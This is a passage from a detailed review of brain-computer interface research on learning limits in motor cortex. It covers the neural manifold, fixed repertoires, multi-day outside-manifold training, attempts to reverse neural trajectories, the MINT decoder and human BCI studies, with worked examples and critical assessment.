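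Some realignment may have happened alongside reassociation. Variance along the new decoder tended to grow more in sessions with more improvement. The trend was weak and was clearest in monkey N (P = 0.02).

These results narrow the constraint that Sadtler and colleagues found. A decoder can lie entirely inside the manifold and still require patterns that a monkey doesn't produce within a session. Galgali and Mante, in *Set in one's thoughts*, a commentary published with the study, point out that the monkeys could have made the required new patterns just by strengthening some of the old ones. A flat subspace extends without limit in each of its directions, so it cannot represent this kind of restriction. The repertoire therefore seems to describe the monkeys' activity more closely than the manifold, which also includes patterns they didn't produce.

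### Choosing among equivalent patterns

The repertoire includes every pattern a monkey produces, however rarely, but it does not determine how often the monkey uses each one. With a BCI, many different patterns can move the cursor in the same way, because eight of the manifold's ten dimensions have no effect on the cursor under any one decoder. Neuroscientists call these eight dimensions output-null and the two that move the cursor output-potent.

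Several of the same researchers examined this freedom in *Constraints on neural redundancy* (Hennig, Golub and colleagues, 2018), using 42 within-manifold sessions from the three monkeys. They tried to predict the output-null activity under the second decoder from the monkey's cursor movements with that decoder and the neural activity recorded under the first. They compared six hypotheses, some from research on muscles, where many combinations of contractions can also produce the same movement.

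| Hypothesis | How the monkey selects output-null activity | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal Firing | Uses the fewest spikes | 73.2% |
| Uncontrolled-uniform | Any value within the units' limits is equally likely | 56.6% |
| Minimal Deviation | Stays as close as possible to one baseline pattern | 30.9% |
| Uncontrolled-empirical | Draws from all earlier activity, whatever the cursor is doing | 23.8% |
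| Persistent Strategy | Starts from the old pattern for that direction and corrects only what moves the cursor | 17.4% |
| Fixed Distribution | Keeps the old pairing between output-potent and output-null activity | 13.4% |

An error of 0% means the predicted and observed histograms of activity match perfectly, and 100% means they do not overlap. With the amount of data available, even a correct hypothesis would have had an error of about 7%. The Fixed Distribution hypothesis had the lowest error in 41 of the 42 sessions.

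Suppose, for example, that only factor 1 moves the cursor under the new decoder. The patterns (2, 5) and (2, −5) then have the same effect on the cursor. If factor 2 was usually near 5 when factor 1 was near 2 under the old decoder, the hypothesis predicts that it will still usually be near 5, even though the monkey could let factor 2 vary freely or bring it to zero to save spikes.

The hardest test for Fixed Distribution concerned the dimensions of neural activity that moved the cursor under the first decoder but not the second. Variance in these dimensions should fall sharply if monkeys avoid unnecessary spikes, and grow if they control only what matters for the task. Hennig and colleagues found a small decrease, closer to the slight fall that Fixed Distribution predicted than to any other hypothesis's prediction.

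This is a stronger regularity than a fixed repertoire, because many different distributions could come from the same set of patterns. It also means that a monkey cannot adjust the manifold's ten dimensions one at a time. But it is weaker evidence of a limit. Output-null activity by definition has no effect on the cursor, so the monkeys gained nothing by changing it and may have kept the old pairing out of habit. Hennig and colleagues note that this resembles the habitual way people recruit their muscles. They add that their monkeys moved the cursor about equally often in every direction, and that a task favoring some directions would have changed the distribution.

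### Sudden changes in engagement

Both analyses compared activity before learning with activity after it, and did not examine the trials in between. Members of the team later tracked activity trial by trial in 46 within-manifold sessions and found that it did not move steadily from its old state to its new one.

For each target, the researchers found the direction in the ten-factor space along which activity varied most from trial to trial under the intuitive decoder. They called a trial's position along this direction its neural engagement. Engagement accounted for about 60% of the variance among trials to the same target, and when it rose, nearly all the units became more active. It was high at the start of a session, then fell, but jumped after a pause of a few minutes and again when the researchers introduced the new decoder. Engagement also tended to rise and fall with the monkey's pupil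 size (the median correlation was 0.27), which suggests a link with arousal, although the researchers could not identify its source.

Under the intuitive decoder, higher engagement usually moved the cursor towards the target faster. A new decoder changed this relationship. Of the 368 targets across all sessions, higher engagement would now speed up the cursor's approach to 220 and slow its approach to the other 148. On the first trial to each target, engagement rose by about the same amount in both groups. This rise was unrelated to what the new decoder required, so the monkeys began with an advantage on some targets and a handicap on others.

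The monkeys reached their best performance in fewer trials on the targets where higher engagement helped (P ≈ 10⁻⁴). The rate of improvement and the final level did not differ significantly between the groups of targets, so the advantage seems to have come from better initial performance. As engagement fell on the targets where it had helped, the monkeys kept only the part of the increase that moved the cursor. Engagement accounts for some of the variation in how quickly monkeys learn within the manifold, but not for differences in their final performance.

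Golub and colleagues compared two periods of fairly settled performance, so their tests would have missed a brief departure from the repertoire in the first trials after the switch. Their finding therefore supports a "fixed repertoire" only in the sense that the repertoire was the same before and after learning.

### Unable, unwilling or out of time

If arousal can shift the activity this much, perhaps the monkeys could have produced new patterns but did not try hard enough. The task never withheld a reward because a monkey had used an old pattern, so the monkeys had only a moderate reason to try. In the example session, monkey J earned a reward on every one of its best 50 trials, even though it took twice as long as before. With half a second of fixed delays per trial, returning to its old speed would have earned it about 70% more rewards per minute.

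Golub and colleagues checked whether a stronger incentive led monkeys to change their repertoire of neural activity patterns more. Some decoders worked well with a monkey's existing repertoire, but others left it slow however it reused its patterns, so it had more to gain from new ones. If motivation were the obstacle, the repertoire should have changed more with the second kind of decoder, but it changed slightly less (P = 0.02). Galgali and Mante add that, among the many ways to reuse old patterns, the monkeys found those that gave the most accurate movements, which is hard to explain by a lack of effort. They still accept that the experiment cannot rule out that the monkeys would have changed their repertoire had they tried harder. That caution is fair because the incentive varied only as a by-product of the choice of decoder, and no monkey faced a task in which old patterns earned no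 reward.

Practice with intuitive decoders did not seem to make the monkeys' repertoires more fixed. Monkey J had used these decoders for about 19 months before these sessions, and monkeys L and N for only two or three, yet L and N showed no more sign of realignment or rescaling than J did. The repertoire also did not become more rigid over the months of the study. Golub and colleagues suggest that an adult animal may have consolidated its repertoire before the experiments, through years of moving its arms.

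Even if the limit on learning is firm, it may not come from the connections within the motor cortex. Changes to those connections would probably have altered the repertoire, which stayed stable. This fits better with a change in the inputs the motor cortex receives, as would happen if a monkey aimed somewhere else. Galgali and Mante explain why such a change might come first. Reassociation could require only that the inputs start the motor cortex from a different familiar state, whereas realignment would require new rules for how activity develops from that state. Artificial networks with recurrent connections, in which units feed back on one another, are notoriously hard to train to follow new rules of this kind. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because the electrodes recorded only the motor cortex and not its inputs.

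Time is the least tested of the alternatives, because the monkeys used a different decoder in each session. Galgali and Mante think new patterns may still be possible over days or weeks, and the faint signs of realignment are consistent with a slow process that had barely begun. To test this, experimenters would have to give a monkey the same decoder day after day.

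## Learning outside the manifold over days

Oby, Golub and colleagues gave two monkeys, L and N, the same outside-manifold decoder day after day. In *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning* (2019), they report that the monkeys gradually improved, partly by producing activity patterns they had not produced at the start.

### Training in steps

Extra days alone might not help a monkey that never tries the patterns that would earn a reward, so the team also tried to lead the monkeys towards them through a series of intermediate decoders. *Method of Incremental Training to Create New Patterns of Physiological Control Signals* (2021), a patent application that describes the training, defines each of them as a weighted mix of the intuitive decoder and the full outside-manifold one:

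M₂(step) = (1 − a/5) × M₂(intuitive) + (a/5) × M₂(outside)

M₂ is again the matrix that turns spike counts into a push on the cursor, and a takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5. In the three-unit example, the intuitive readout was (1, 0, 1)/√2 and one outside-manifold readout was (1, 1, 0)/√2. The second step between them is (1, 0.4, 0.6)/√2, which gives unit 2 a little influence and reduces unit 3's. The team added the half step to 4.5 to keep the monkeys motivated.

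Monkey N moved to the next step once it had succeeded on at least 80% of its last 40 trials and its times had levelled off. For monkey L, the experimenters judged by eye when to move on, because it gave up more easily and they feared a fixed rule would disrupt its learning. On later days the monkeys usually started at step 3. After reaching the full decoder, monkey N practised it for about three more days and monkey L for about four and a half days.

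To separate the effect of the steps from that of time, the team also ran experiments with only one of them or neither.

| Training | Monkey L | Monkey N |
|---|---|---|
| Outside-manifold, many days, with steps | 9 (7 to 16 days each) | 6 (6 to 11 days each) |
| Outside-manifold, many days, no steps | 6 (3 to 7 days each) | 5 (5 days each) |
| Outside-manifold, one day, with steps | 12 | 15 |
| Outside-manifold, one day, no steps | 13 | 8 |
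| Within-manifold, one day | 11 | 11 |

Steps were not effective within a single day, and training for several days without steps led to inconsistent learning. With steps and several days of training, the monkeys improved gradually, but with dips and rebounds. The patent application attributes these fluctuations to the normal course of learning a skill, the monkeys' motivation and day-to-day changes in the recordings.

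The runs with steps were mostly longer than those without, so some of their advantage in the table may come from the extra days.

The learning score had changed since 2014. It now used the reward rate R, the number of successful trials per unit of time, over 40 consecutive trials:

amount of learning = (R_later − R_first) / (R_intuitive − R_first)

If a monkey earns 40 rewards a minute with the intuitive decoder, 10 when the new one first appears and 25 after practice, its score is 15/30 = 0.5. For a run of many days, the team used the best 40 trials from the best day, so a long run had more chances to produce a high score than a single session. But the results were similar when the team used only the first day with the full decoder after the steps, or only the last day, so this choice does not explain the improvement.

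### Recognising a new pattern

Aaron Batista, one of the senior researchers, said in Neuroscience News' *Researchers discover how the brain changes when mastering a new skill* that the team knew "by construction" that the monkeys lacked the patterns they needed. The monkeys did need new patterns to control the cursor well, but, as in 2014, familiar patterns had some effect on it from the start, so a monkey could have improved just by using those better. To show that the monkeys had learned new patterns, the team had to find them in the recordings.

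It is hard to tell directly whether a pattern of neural activity is new. In a space with about 90 dimensions, even many thousands of recorded points leave nearly everything empty, so almost any later point will be some distance from all the earlier ones. Oby and colleagues looked instead at the two dimensions that the decoder uses. They took the patterns a monkey had produced with the intuitive decoder and calculated the cursor velocity that each would give through the outside-manifold decoder. They dropped the outermost 5% of these velocities, drew the smallest polygon around the rest, and called its edge the speed limit.

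Because the decoder is linear, any weighted average of the patterns used to draw the polygon also produces a velocity inside it. A pattern that produces a velocity outside the polygon therefore cannot be one of those patterns or a weighted average of them, so the team classed it as new.

The three-unit example shows what the test can and cannot detect. Suppose the familiar patterns (a, b, a) all satisfy a² + b² ≤ 1, so that units 1 and 2 never reach their highest activity at the same time. With the readout (1, 1, 0)/√2, the highest velocity a familiar pattern can produce is 1. The other patterns below all keep each unit within its old range of −1 to 1.

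| Pattern | Velocity | Beyond the speed limit? | Velocity from the part inside the manifold | Velocity from the part outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71, 0.71) | 1 | No | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.41 | Yes | 1.41 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | Yes | 1.06 | 0.35 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 0.71 | No | 0 | 0.71 |

The last pattern is the most unusual of the four, since units 1 and 3 had always varied together. The test misses this pattern because it moves the cursor slowly, so the test undercounts new patterns.

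It could also overcount them, because the 5% of familiar patterns that the team had dropped lie beyond the edge, and a monkey might have used those more often. That would increase the share of fast velocities without moving them further from the edge, but they did move further out as the days passed. The results also held when the team drew the polygon around 98% or all of the familiar velocities.

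### Inside or outside, and cause or by-product

A pattern can be new without leaving the manifold, as (1, 1, 1) is in the table. To tell the two cases apart, the team split each pattern u into the part that lies in the manifold and the remainder:

u_inside = UUᵀu

where the columns of U are perpendicular axes of length 1 that span the manifold from the first day. They passed u_inside through the decoder to find how much of the progress towards the target it accounted for, and credited the rest to the part outside.

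On the last day of one run, most of the progress came from the part inside the manifold for some new patterns and from the part outside it for others. Private noise gives every pattern some outside part, so averages are better evidence than single patterns. For many targets, the average contribution from outside the manifold rose between the first day and later ones. For others, the monkeys learned mainly through new patterns inside it, and sometimes one part got worse while the other improved enough to make up for it. So the monkeys did change how their units varied together, but that was not the only way they learned outside-manifold decoders.

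The team's strongest claim is that the new patterns caused the new skill. Because the experimenters wrote the decoder, they could calculate how each pattern affected the cursor. Across days, how far the patterns went beyond the speed limit also correlated with the increase in progress (r = 0.40, P = 0.0002).

That correlation is weaker support than it looks, because both quantities come from the same cursor velocities and some relationship is expected. It does show that the extra speed tended to point towards the target. But it leaves about 84% of the variation in progress unexplained, so better use of old patterns may also have contributed. The causal claim is sound for how the patterns moved the cursor, but not for what produced the patterns. Steven Chase, another of the researchers, suggested that practice builds new synaptic connections, but the electrodes recorded only spikes and could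 not show this directly.

The patterns described as new may not be new to the monkey. The familiar patterns came from about 200 trials of moving a cursor to eight targets, and the monkey surely produces others when it climbs, grasps and feeds itself. It may have learned to call up one of these during the task. Sakellaridi (2019) raises the related possibility that BCI learning in general relies on manipulating a variable that already organises natural movement, such as aiming direction. This would change the activity of many neurons together without any neuron adapting individually. Aiming in a new direction would not easily explain why units that used to rise and fall together stopped doing so, but reusing a pattern from another behaviour might.

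Changes in the recordings are less of a concern. Over two weeks, an electrode can start to pick up different cells, which would change how the units vary together without any learning, but there is no reason such a change should push the cursor towards whichever target is on the screen.

The team tested within-manifold decoders only in single sessions, so they could not tell whether long practice produces new patterns whenever they would help the monkey, or mainly when a decoder lies outside the manifold. Giving a monkey the same within-manifold decoder for a week would have been a useful control.

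### What learning leaves behind

If a monkey changes its activity to suit a new decoder, it might lose some of its skill with the old one. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024), in *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, looked for signs of this in the last block of 43 within-manifold sessions with monkeys J, L and N, when the intuitive decoder had returned. They passed the activity from that block through the new decoder, which no longer controlled the cursor, and calculated how well it would have worked. The memory trace is the improvement since the first block:

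memory trace = progress through the new decoder (last block) − progress through the new decoder (first block)

Suppose the intuitive decoder reads only factor 1 and the new decoder reads only factor 2. Before learning, a monkey moves the cursor with the pattern (3, 0). If it uses (3, 1) when the intuitive decoder returns after learning, the cursor moves as before, but the same activity would give a velocity of 1 through the new decoder, up from 0. The trace is this increase of 1, and it lies in factor 2, which is output-null for the intuitive decoder.

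Activity did not return to its old state, and on average it had become more suitable for the new decoder (P ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸ across 344 targets). This trace was positive for 218 of the targets, and for these it lay mainly in output-null dimensions. It tended to be larger where the monkey had learned more. In monkey L, which learned less than the other two, the average trace did not differ significantly from zero.

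Random drift in the activity or the recordings would not produce this result. Because the decoders are linear, a general shift that helps with one target should hurt with the opposite one, yet the traces were positive on average across all eight targets. The monkeys also did not seem to be compromising between the two decoders, because the traces were larger, not smaller, for the 48 targets they reached faster than they had in the first block.

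These findings qualify the Fixed Distribution result of Hennig and colleagues, in which output-null activity kept its old pairing with the activity that moved the cursor. An hour of learning shifted that pairing somewhat, even though the task did not reward the shift once the intuitive decoder was back. Losey and colleagues suggest that the trace would give a monkey a head start if the new decoder returned. They did not test this, and they followed the trace for only about an hour.

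No one has measured memory traces in monkeys after outside-manifold learning, but simulations predict that they would be larger than after within-manifold learning. Recurrent networks of 400 units, trained on the same sequence of decoders, develop traces without any built-in mechanism to protect old skills. In one set of simulations, where both types of decoder started with equal errors, the networks learned the outside-manifold decoders less well but kept larger traces of them. After the return to the familiar decoder, the networks quickly overwrote what they had learned about within-manifold decoders, which use much the same activity as the familiar one, and kept more of what they had learned about outside-manifold decoders. If monkeys are similar, skills that take longer to learn may also be harder to disturb.

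The simulations also show that a missing trace is poor evidence of forgetting. When the networks received a strong signal indicating which decoder was in use, the traces shrank, but the networks retained what they had learned about the new decoder.

### Earlier experiments in which monkeys seemed to learn anything

Experiments long before 2014 had shown that monkeys could learn to control motor cortex activity with seemingly little constraint. In *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity* (1969), Eberhard Fetz rewarded monkeys with food when a single neuron fired rapidly, usually while they heard or saw a signal that tracked its firing rate. After several training sessions, the monkeys could raise the activity of newly found neurons by 50% to 500%.

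Fetz's task rewarded the activity of one neuron regardless of what the others did. In the three-unit example, a monkey rewarded for activating unit 1 can use the familiar pattern (1, 0, 1), because unit 3's activity does not affect the reward. The monkey would have to leave the manifold only if the task rewarded it for raising unit 1's activity while lowering unit 3's. A monkey can therefore control almost any single neuron even if the combinations of activity it can produce are tightly limited.

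Jarosiewicz, Chase and colleagues came closer to the 2014 design in *Functional network reorganization during learning in a brain-computer interface paradigm* (2008). They changed the decoder for only some of the recorded neurons, rotating the direction in which each one pushed the cursor. The monkeys compensated within a session. Much of the neural change was common to the whole population, as if the monkeys were aiming to one side of the target, which requires only familiar patterns. But the neurons with rotated directions also changed somewhat differently from the rest. This may be an early sign of the more selective change that outside-manifold decoders require, but the experiment cannot determine this because it did not measure a manifold.

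Ganguly and Carmena (2009) provide the apparent counterexample closest to the 2014 experiment. They kept the decoder and the recorded neurons the same for days, and their monkeys improved until each had a stable pattern of activity for controlling the cursor, which it could recall at the start of a new day. They then shuffled the decoder's weights among the neurons, much as an outside-manifold perturbation does. The monkeys also learned the shuffled decoder and could still use the first one afterwards.

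Two differences reconcile this with the failures of 2014. The monkeys had days to learn, as monkeys L and N later did. They also controlled the cursor with far fewer neurons, 10 to 15, as Lebedev (2017) notes in a commentary on *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*. If 15 neurons vary together in five dimensions, a readout in a random direction has, on average, a third of its squared length inside the manifold. With 90 units and ten dimensions, the average is a ninth. Familiar patterns are therefore likely to work better through a shuffled decoder when there are few neurons, and some of Ganguly and Carmena's shuffled decoders may have required few new patterns.

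The 2014 result therefore applies to learning within one day. Over a few hundred trials, monkeys learn much better when a decoder uses their existing activity patterns than when it requires new ones. Over one or two weeks, they can also learn some decoders that require new patterns, partly by changing how their neurons vary together. They do this most reliably when intermediate decoders lead up to the final one. The manifold limits how fast a monkey learns, but no experiment has yet shown whether it also limits what a monkey can eventually learn. The study by Oby and colleagues can't settle this because it used only two monkeys and decoders that already let familiar activity move the cursor a little.

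## Asking monkeys to run neural activity backwards

The experiments so far tested which activity patterns a monkey can produce, but not the order in which it can produce them. A monkey might be able to produce each pattern in its repertoire but not in every order. Oby, Degenhart and colleagues tested this in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025) by rewarding monkeys for producing a familiar sequence of patterns in reverse. The monkeys could not do it within one to two hours.

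### Flow fields

Because neurons in the motor cortex are connected, their activity at one moment partly determines their activity at the next. Athalye and colleagues (2023) express this as

xₜ₊₁ = h(xₜ) + inputₜ + noiseₜ

Here xₜ is the current activity pattern and h is the rule that gives the next pattern when there is no input or noise. Experimenters usually cannot measure the input or the noise. Drawing an arrow from every pattern x to h(x) gives a flow field, which shows where the activity tends to go next from each point in neural space.

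Suppose two factors describe the activity, and h turns the pattern (a, b) into (−b, a) at each step. Activity then circles anticlockwise around its average and returns to its starting point after four steps. Suppose also that the pattern (1, 0) puts a cursor on target A and (−1, 0) puts it on target B. On the way from A to B the activity passes through (0, 1), and on the way back it passes through (0, −1).

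| Step | Where h alone leads | Input needed |
|---|---|---|
| From A, (1, 0), to (0, 1) | (0, 1) | None |
| From (0, 1) to B, (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | None |
| Reversed: from B to (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 2) |
| Reversed: from (0, 1) to A | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Staying at (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The reversed path contains only familiar patterns, so neither the manifold nor the repertoire rules it out. But at every step the input has to cancel the flow and push the activity the other way. Whether a monkey can do this depends on the network's controllability, which is how easily inputs can push its activity in a given direction.

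Neuroscientists had good reason to expect flow fields in the brain before anyone tried to reverse one. Pecchia's *The one-way paths of neural population activity*, an article from Carnegie Mellon University, traces the idea to the network models of the physicist John Hopfield, in which fixed sequences of activity carry out computations such as storing a memory. *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing*, a review of experiments in which animals judge or produce intervals of time, reports that neural activity recorded in these tasks tends to follow smooth, untangled paths. A path is tangled if the activity passes through nearly the same pattern twice and heads in a very different direction each time. Running a path both forwards and backwards would be an extreme case of tangling, since each pattern would lead sometimes to the one after it and sometimes to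 the one before it.

Yet, as with the manifold, a recording of orderly paths does not show whether the animal could have produced others.

### The reversal task

The researchers first had monkeys move a cursor back and forth between two targets, A and B. They then looked for a two-dimensional view of the neural activity in which the path from A to B differed from the path from B to A. In many views, the two paths look the same. In the example above, both trips look like the same straight line if you plot only factor 1, but if you plot both factors, one trip curves upwards and the other downwards.

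Next, they showed the monkeys the cursor in the view that separated the paths. The cursor's position now reflected the current activity pattern, so the monkeys could see how their activity moved between the targets. In the earlier experiments, which used velocity decoders, the cursor's position depended on the accumulated effects of many past patterns.

Finally, the researchers rewarded the monkeys for following a natural path in reverse. In the example, a monkey would have to go from B to A along the upper curve, which it had previously followed only from A to B. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) adds that the tests included sideways departures from the usual sequence.

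Neither the visual feedback nor the reward was enough to make the monkeys reverse their neural activity. Aaron Batista, one of the senior researchers, said in the Pittsburgh article that the monkeys found it "nearly impossible" to deviate from their usual sequences. The article describes the practice as extended, but Byron Yu, the other senior researcher, was more precise, telling Pecchia that the sequences were "obligatory on a one-to-two-hour timescale".

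This is much better evidence of a constraint than a recording of stereotyped paths, because the monkeys had a reason to do something else. It also avoids two problems with the earlier learning experiments. The monkeys could produce the patterns they needed along the path, because they had produced them shortly before in the opposite order. And following the old path did not meet the task's demand, whereas old habits still earned rewards in the reassociation experiments.

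The task was also more lenient than a full reversal of neural activity. The screen showed two dimensions, which left the monkeys free to do anything in the others. They could have taken the cursor back along the upper curve with patterns that differed from the original ones in the hidden dimensions, and they still failed. (Had they succeeded, the same freedom would have made the result hard to interpret, since the full path through neural space might not have been reversed at all.)

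### Slow learning and hidden inputs

Batista called the experiment "a direct causal test" of the idea that neural activity follows fixed sequences. But as in the 2014 study, the researchers changed the task, not the connections or inputs that might produce the sequences, so the experiment cannot show which of these is responsible.

The study also does not rule out slow learning. *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (Orsborn, 2025), a commentary on the study, concludes that the temporal patterns of population activity "cannot change rapidly", and compares them to a tennis serve that stops improving despite hours of practice. The qualification "rapidly" is right, because monkeys needed a week or two to learn some outside-manifold decoders, and a failure to reverse a path in two hours does not show that they would fail after two weeks. Yu suggested that a change in these temporal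 patterns would presumably mean that the animal had learned a new skill or was performing a new computation.

The role of inputs is harder to settle. Suppose the connections in the two-factor example produced no flow, so that activity stayed where it was unless an input moved it. Another brain area could still take it from A to B by sending the input (−1, 1) and then (−1, −1). The activity would pass through (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) as before, and the average recording from the motor cortex would look identical. If that other area always sent its inputs in the same order, the monkey would also fail the reversal task.

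*Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation* (Galgali, Sahani and Mante, 2023) addresses this problem using the small differences between repeated trials. The method subtracts the average path for a task condition and tracks how the remaining deviations develop. In the example, suppose chance moves the activity off its path by (0.1, 0). If the connections produce the circling, the deviation will circle too and become (0, 0.1) at the next step. If inputs that are identical on every trial produce the path and the connections produce no flow, the deviation will remain (0.1, 0). The method can partly solve the problem, but inputs that vary from trial to trial could still make the results hard to interpret.

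*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* provides direct evidence that circling activity need not arise within the motor cortex alone. Researchers applied sudden loads to monkeys' arms and recorded neural activity as the animals corrected their posture. Activity circled in both the motor cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body. A loop from the brain to the arm and back could produce this pattern without strong recurrent connections inside the motor cortex. The monkeys in the reversal task controlled a cursor, so the arm matters less there, but loops through vision or other brain areas remain possible.

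### A sparse manifold instead of a flat one

If activity can move through neural space only in certain directions, a flat subspace describes the constraint incompletely, because it implies that every route between two points is equally available. In *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding*, Perkins, Amematsro and colleagues (2023) suggest a different geometry, in which activity may have dozens or even hundreds of factors but the flow field keeps it out of most of the space they define. When a monkey turns a hand pedal at different speeds, for example, its neural activity occupies something like a hollow tube in at least seven dimensions, with speed changing along the tube's length.

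In a flat subspace, the point halfway between two common patterns should also be fairly common, but in the sparse picture it may never occur. The two-factor example is sparse in this sense because the activity circles around (0, 0), the point halfway between A and B, without passing through it. Bayones and colleagues would call the flat description a population subspace and reserve "manifold" for a reproducible and possibly curved structure, which could come from the circuit's dynamics or from the variables the activity encodes.

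Perkins and colleagues found that similar movements could occur with very different neural activity. They compared pairs of moments in the pedalling task and scaled all distances so that the average was 1. When the pedal's position and speed were nearly the same (a distance below 0.1), the distance between the neural patterns ranged from 0.02 to 1.46. Similar neural patterns never occurred with very different movements.

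They then built a decoder, MINT, on the assumption that activity stays close to paths it has followed before. It works in four steps:

1. It stores the average neural path for each movement in the training data, along with the matching behaviour.
2. For every stored neural state, it calculates how likely the last few hundred milliseconds of spikes would be if the activity had just followed the path to that state.
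3. It picks the most likely state, x₁, and the most likely state on any other path, x₂, and finds the mixture (1 − α)x₁ + αx₂ that best explains the spikes, with α between 0 and 1.
4. It mixes the two matching behaviours in the same proportions to estimate the movement.

The second step uses the order of events as well as the current pattern. If two paths cross the same region in different directions, this step can use the recent spikes to distinguish them.

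Perkins and colleagues compared MINT with four other decoders on recordings from four tasks. Two of them, the Kalman filter and the Wiener filter, assume roughly linear relationships between neural activity and movement. The other two were neural networks, which can learn more complex relationships. Sadtler and colleagues had adapted the Kalman filter for their 2014 decoder. The table gives the average R² for velocity, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

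| Decoder | Average R² for velocity |
|---|---|
| MINT | 0.841 |
| Feedforward neural network | 0.837 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.830 |
| Wiener filter | 0.719 |
| Kalman filter | 0.630 |

MINT beat the two linear methods in every comparison. To test whether it was a better algorithm in general, the researchers also generated artificial data that came closer to the Kalman filter's assumptions. The Kalman filter performed about as well as MINT on those data, which suggests that MINT does better on real recordings because it matches the activity better.

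Perkins and colleagues ran a more informative test, which measured generalisation. A monkey pushed on a fixed handle with a force that rose steadily, fell steadily or followed a wave. They trained MINT and a Wiener filter only on the steady changes, which covered the full range of forces. If each force had its own place in a flat subspace, the Wiener filter should have decoded any new sequence of the same forces well. Both decoders did well on a slow wave of 0.25 cycles per second and badly on a fast one of 3 cycles per second. During the fast wave, the recorded spikes were often unlikely under every state MINT could construct, which would be expected if the activity had moved to a part of neural space that the training data did not cover.

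These results support the sparse picture as a description of motor cortex activity, but they are weaker evidence of a limit on what an animal can do. The researchers tested all the decoders on stored recordings, so no animal had a chance to adapt to them or a reason to leave its usual paths of neural activity. The neural networks also came close to MINT's performance without its assumptions. They clearly beat it in only one task, in which the monkey reached from one arbitrary point to the next and didn't repeat movements. Perkins and colleagues suggest that MINT struggled there partly because it had no repeated trials from which to estimate average paths. Activity may also look more stereotyped when the task is repetitive.

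Perkins and colleagues rely on BCI experiments, including the reversal study, for the claim that animals cannot make their neural activity leave its usual paths. This evidence fits well with the evidence from the decoder, because the decoder indicates the shape of the space that the activity occupies, and the reversal task shows that monkeys cannot readily change the direction in which the activity moves through that space.

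### How far the motor cortex runs by itself

The strictest version of the flow-field idea is that the motor cortex needs almost no input once a movement has begun. The starting pattern and the local connections then determine everything that follows:

dr/dt = Ar + b

Here r is the list of firing rates, dr/dt is how fast they are changing, and A and b are fixed. The equation has no term for input, so if it is correct, two movements can differ midway only if their starting patterns differed.

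*Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two men, JJ and RD, who had lost control of their hands after spinal cord injuries. The men used a BCI to move a cursor to targets. In some blocks the cursor was very responsive, and with some help from the computer, JJ reached the target in 0.43 seconds on average and RD in 0.79 seconds. In other blocks the cursor was sluggish, and they had to keep trying to move it for about two seconds.

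In both conditions, the activity changed quickly at the start of the movement. Its rate of change then dropped by about 92% and stayed near its resting level while the cursor kept moving. The activity in the last 300 milliseconds still indicated which target the men were aiming for, so they had not stopped trying. Fast and slow movements to the same target began with similar activity and diverged mainly in the later, steadier phase. The strict equation predicts the opposite. Yin and colleagues attribute the divergence to inputs from outside the local motor cortex.

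RD also did two other versions of the task. In one, the cursor's responsiveness changed unpredictably between trials, so he could not prepare differently for fast and slow movements. In the other, the responsiveness stayed the same but the targets were near or far. The same pattern appeared in both, so preparation or the cursor's responsiveness alone is unlikely to explain the result.

A more complicated flow field could still produce the divergence without any input, if the flow differed between the regions reached by fast and slow movements. To check this, Yin and colleagues fitted a model that could switch between several linear flow fields. They reasoned that if this explanation were right, the model would need at least three, one for the start of a movement and separate ones for the later parts of fast and slow movements. Two were enough, and the model used any additional ones only sporadically.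 They acknowledge that this does not exclude every nonlinear system, and they did not identify the source of the inputs. They cite evidence that seeing the cursor affects the motor cortex only weakly when the body does not move, which counts against visual feedback, an obvious candidate.

From these results they conclude more broadly that there are "no constraints on the dynamical trajectories" by which activity reaches different points on the manifold. This claim seems to contradict the reversal study, and it is stronger than their experiment supports. JJ and RD kept their activity nearly still for longer when the task required it, but they never had to visit the same patterns in the opposite order. In the two-factor example, staying at (0, 1) takes an input of length 1.4 at each step, while going backwards takes an input of length 2. A brain might well be able to supply the first input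 but not the second, particularly if it holds activity still in every slow movement and has never had to reverse it.

The human results weaken the interpretation that the monkeys failed because of a constraint within the motor cortex alone. If inputs shape motor cortex activity throughout a BCI movement, the one-way paths may belong to a larger circuit that includes the motor cortex, and a recording from the motor cortex would not show which part of that circuit prevents reversal. A reversal task with people could help, because people, unlike monkeys, can say whether they understood the task and which strategies they tried. For example, JJ controlled the cursor by imagining that his thumb was pushing a joystick, and RD by imagining that he was pointing a finger at the cursor as it moved.

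## Experiments with people

People can report what they were trying to do, and experimenters can tell them which strategies to use. Sakellaridi, Christopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Variable Learning for Brain-Machine Interface Control by Human Anterior Intraparietal Cortex*, made use of both with one paralysed woman. She regained control of a cursor when she could do so by imagining a different movement, but not otherwise. Later studies investigated related questions in about 40 healthy volunteers using brain scans and scalp recordings, which measure signals very different from spikes.

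### Familiar aims in parietal cortex

The experiment followed up earlier work with monkeys. *Volitional control of neural activity relies on the natural motor repertoire* (Hwang, Bailey and Andersen, 2013) tested the assumption that an animal can learn to control one neuron regardless of the movements that neuron normally accompanies. The recordings came from the parietal reach region, where neurons encode the location of a target. The monkeys learned to change the chosen neuron's activity, but neurons that had no effect on the task also changed, as they would if the animal had planned a different reach. Hwang and colleagues concluded that the monkeys had searched their natural repertoire of movements for one that worked.

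That conclusion rests on an inference about what the monkeys were doing. Learning might have altered the connections of many neurons at once, including those with no effect on the task. A monkey might also have solved the problem by thinking about an unrelated part of its body, such as its toes, and the experimenters could not have instructed it not to.

Sakellaridi and colleagues worked with N.S., a 60-year-old woman paralysed in all four limbs. She had an array of 96 electrodes in the anterior intraparietal area (AIP), a part of the parietal cortex specialised for grasping. They told her to attempt movements with her right wrist only, and after each trial she reported the direction as a position on a clock face. Each session lasted about an hour.

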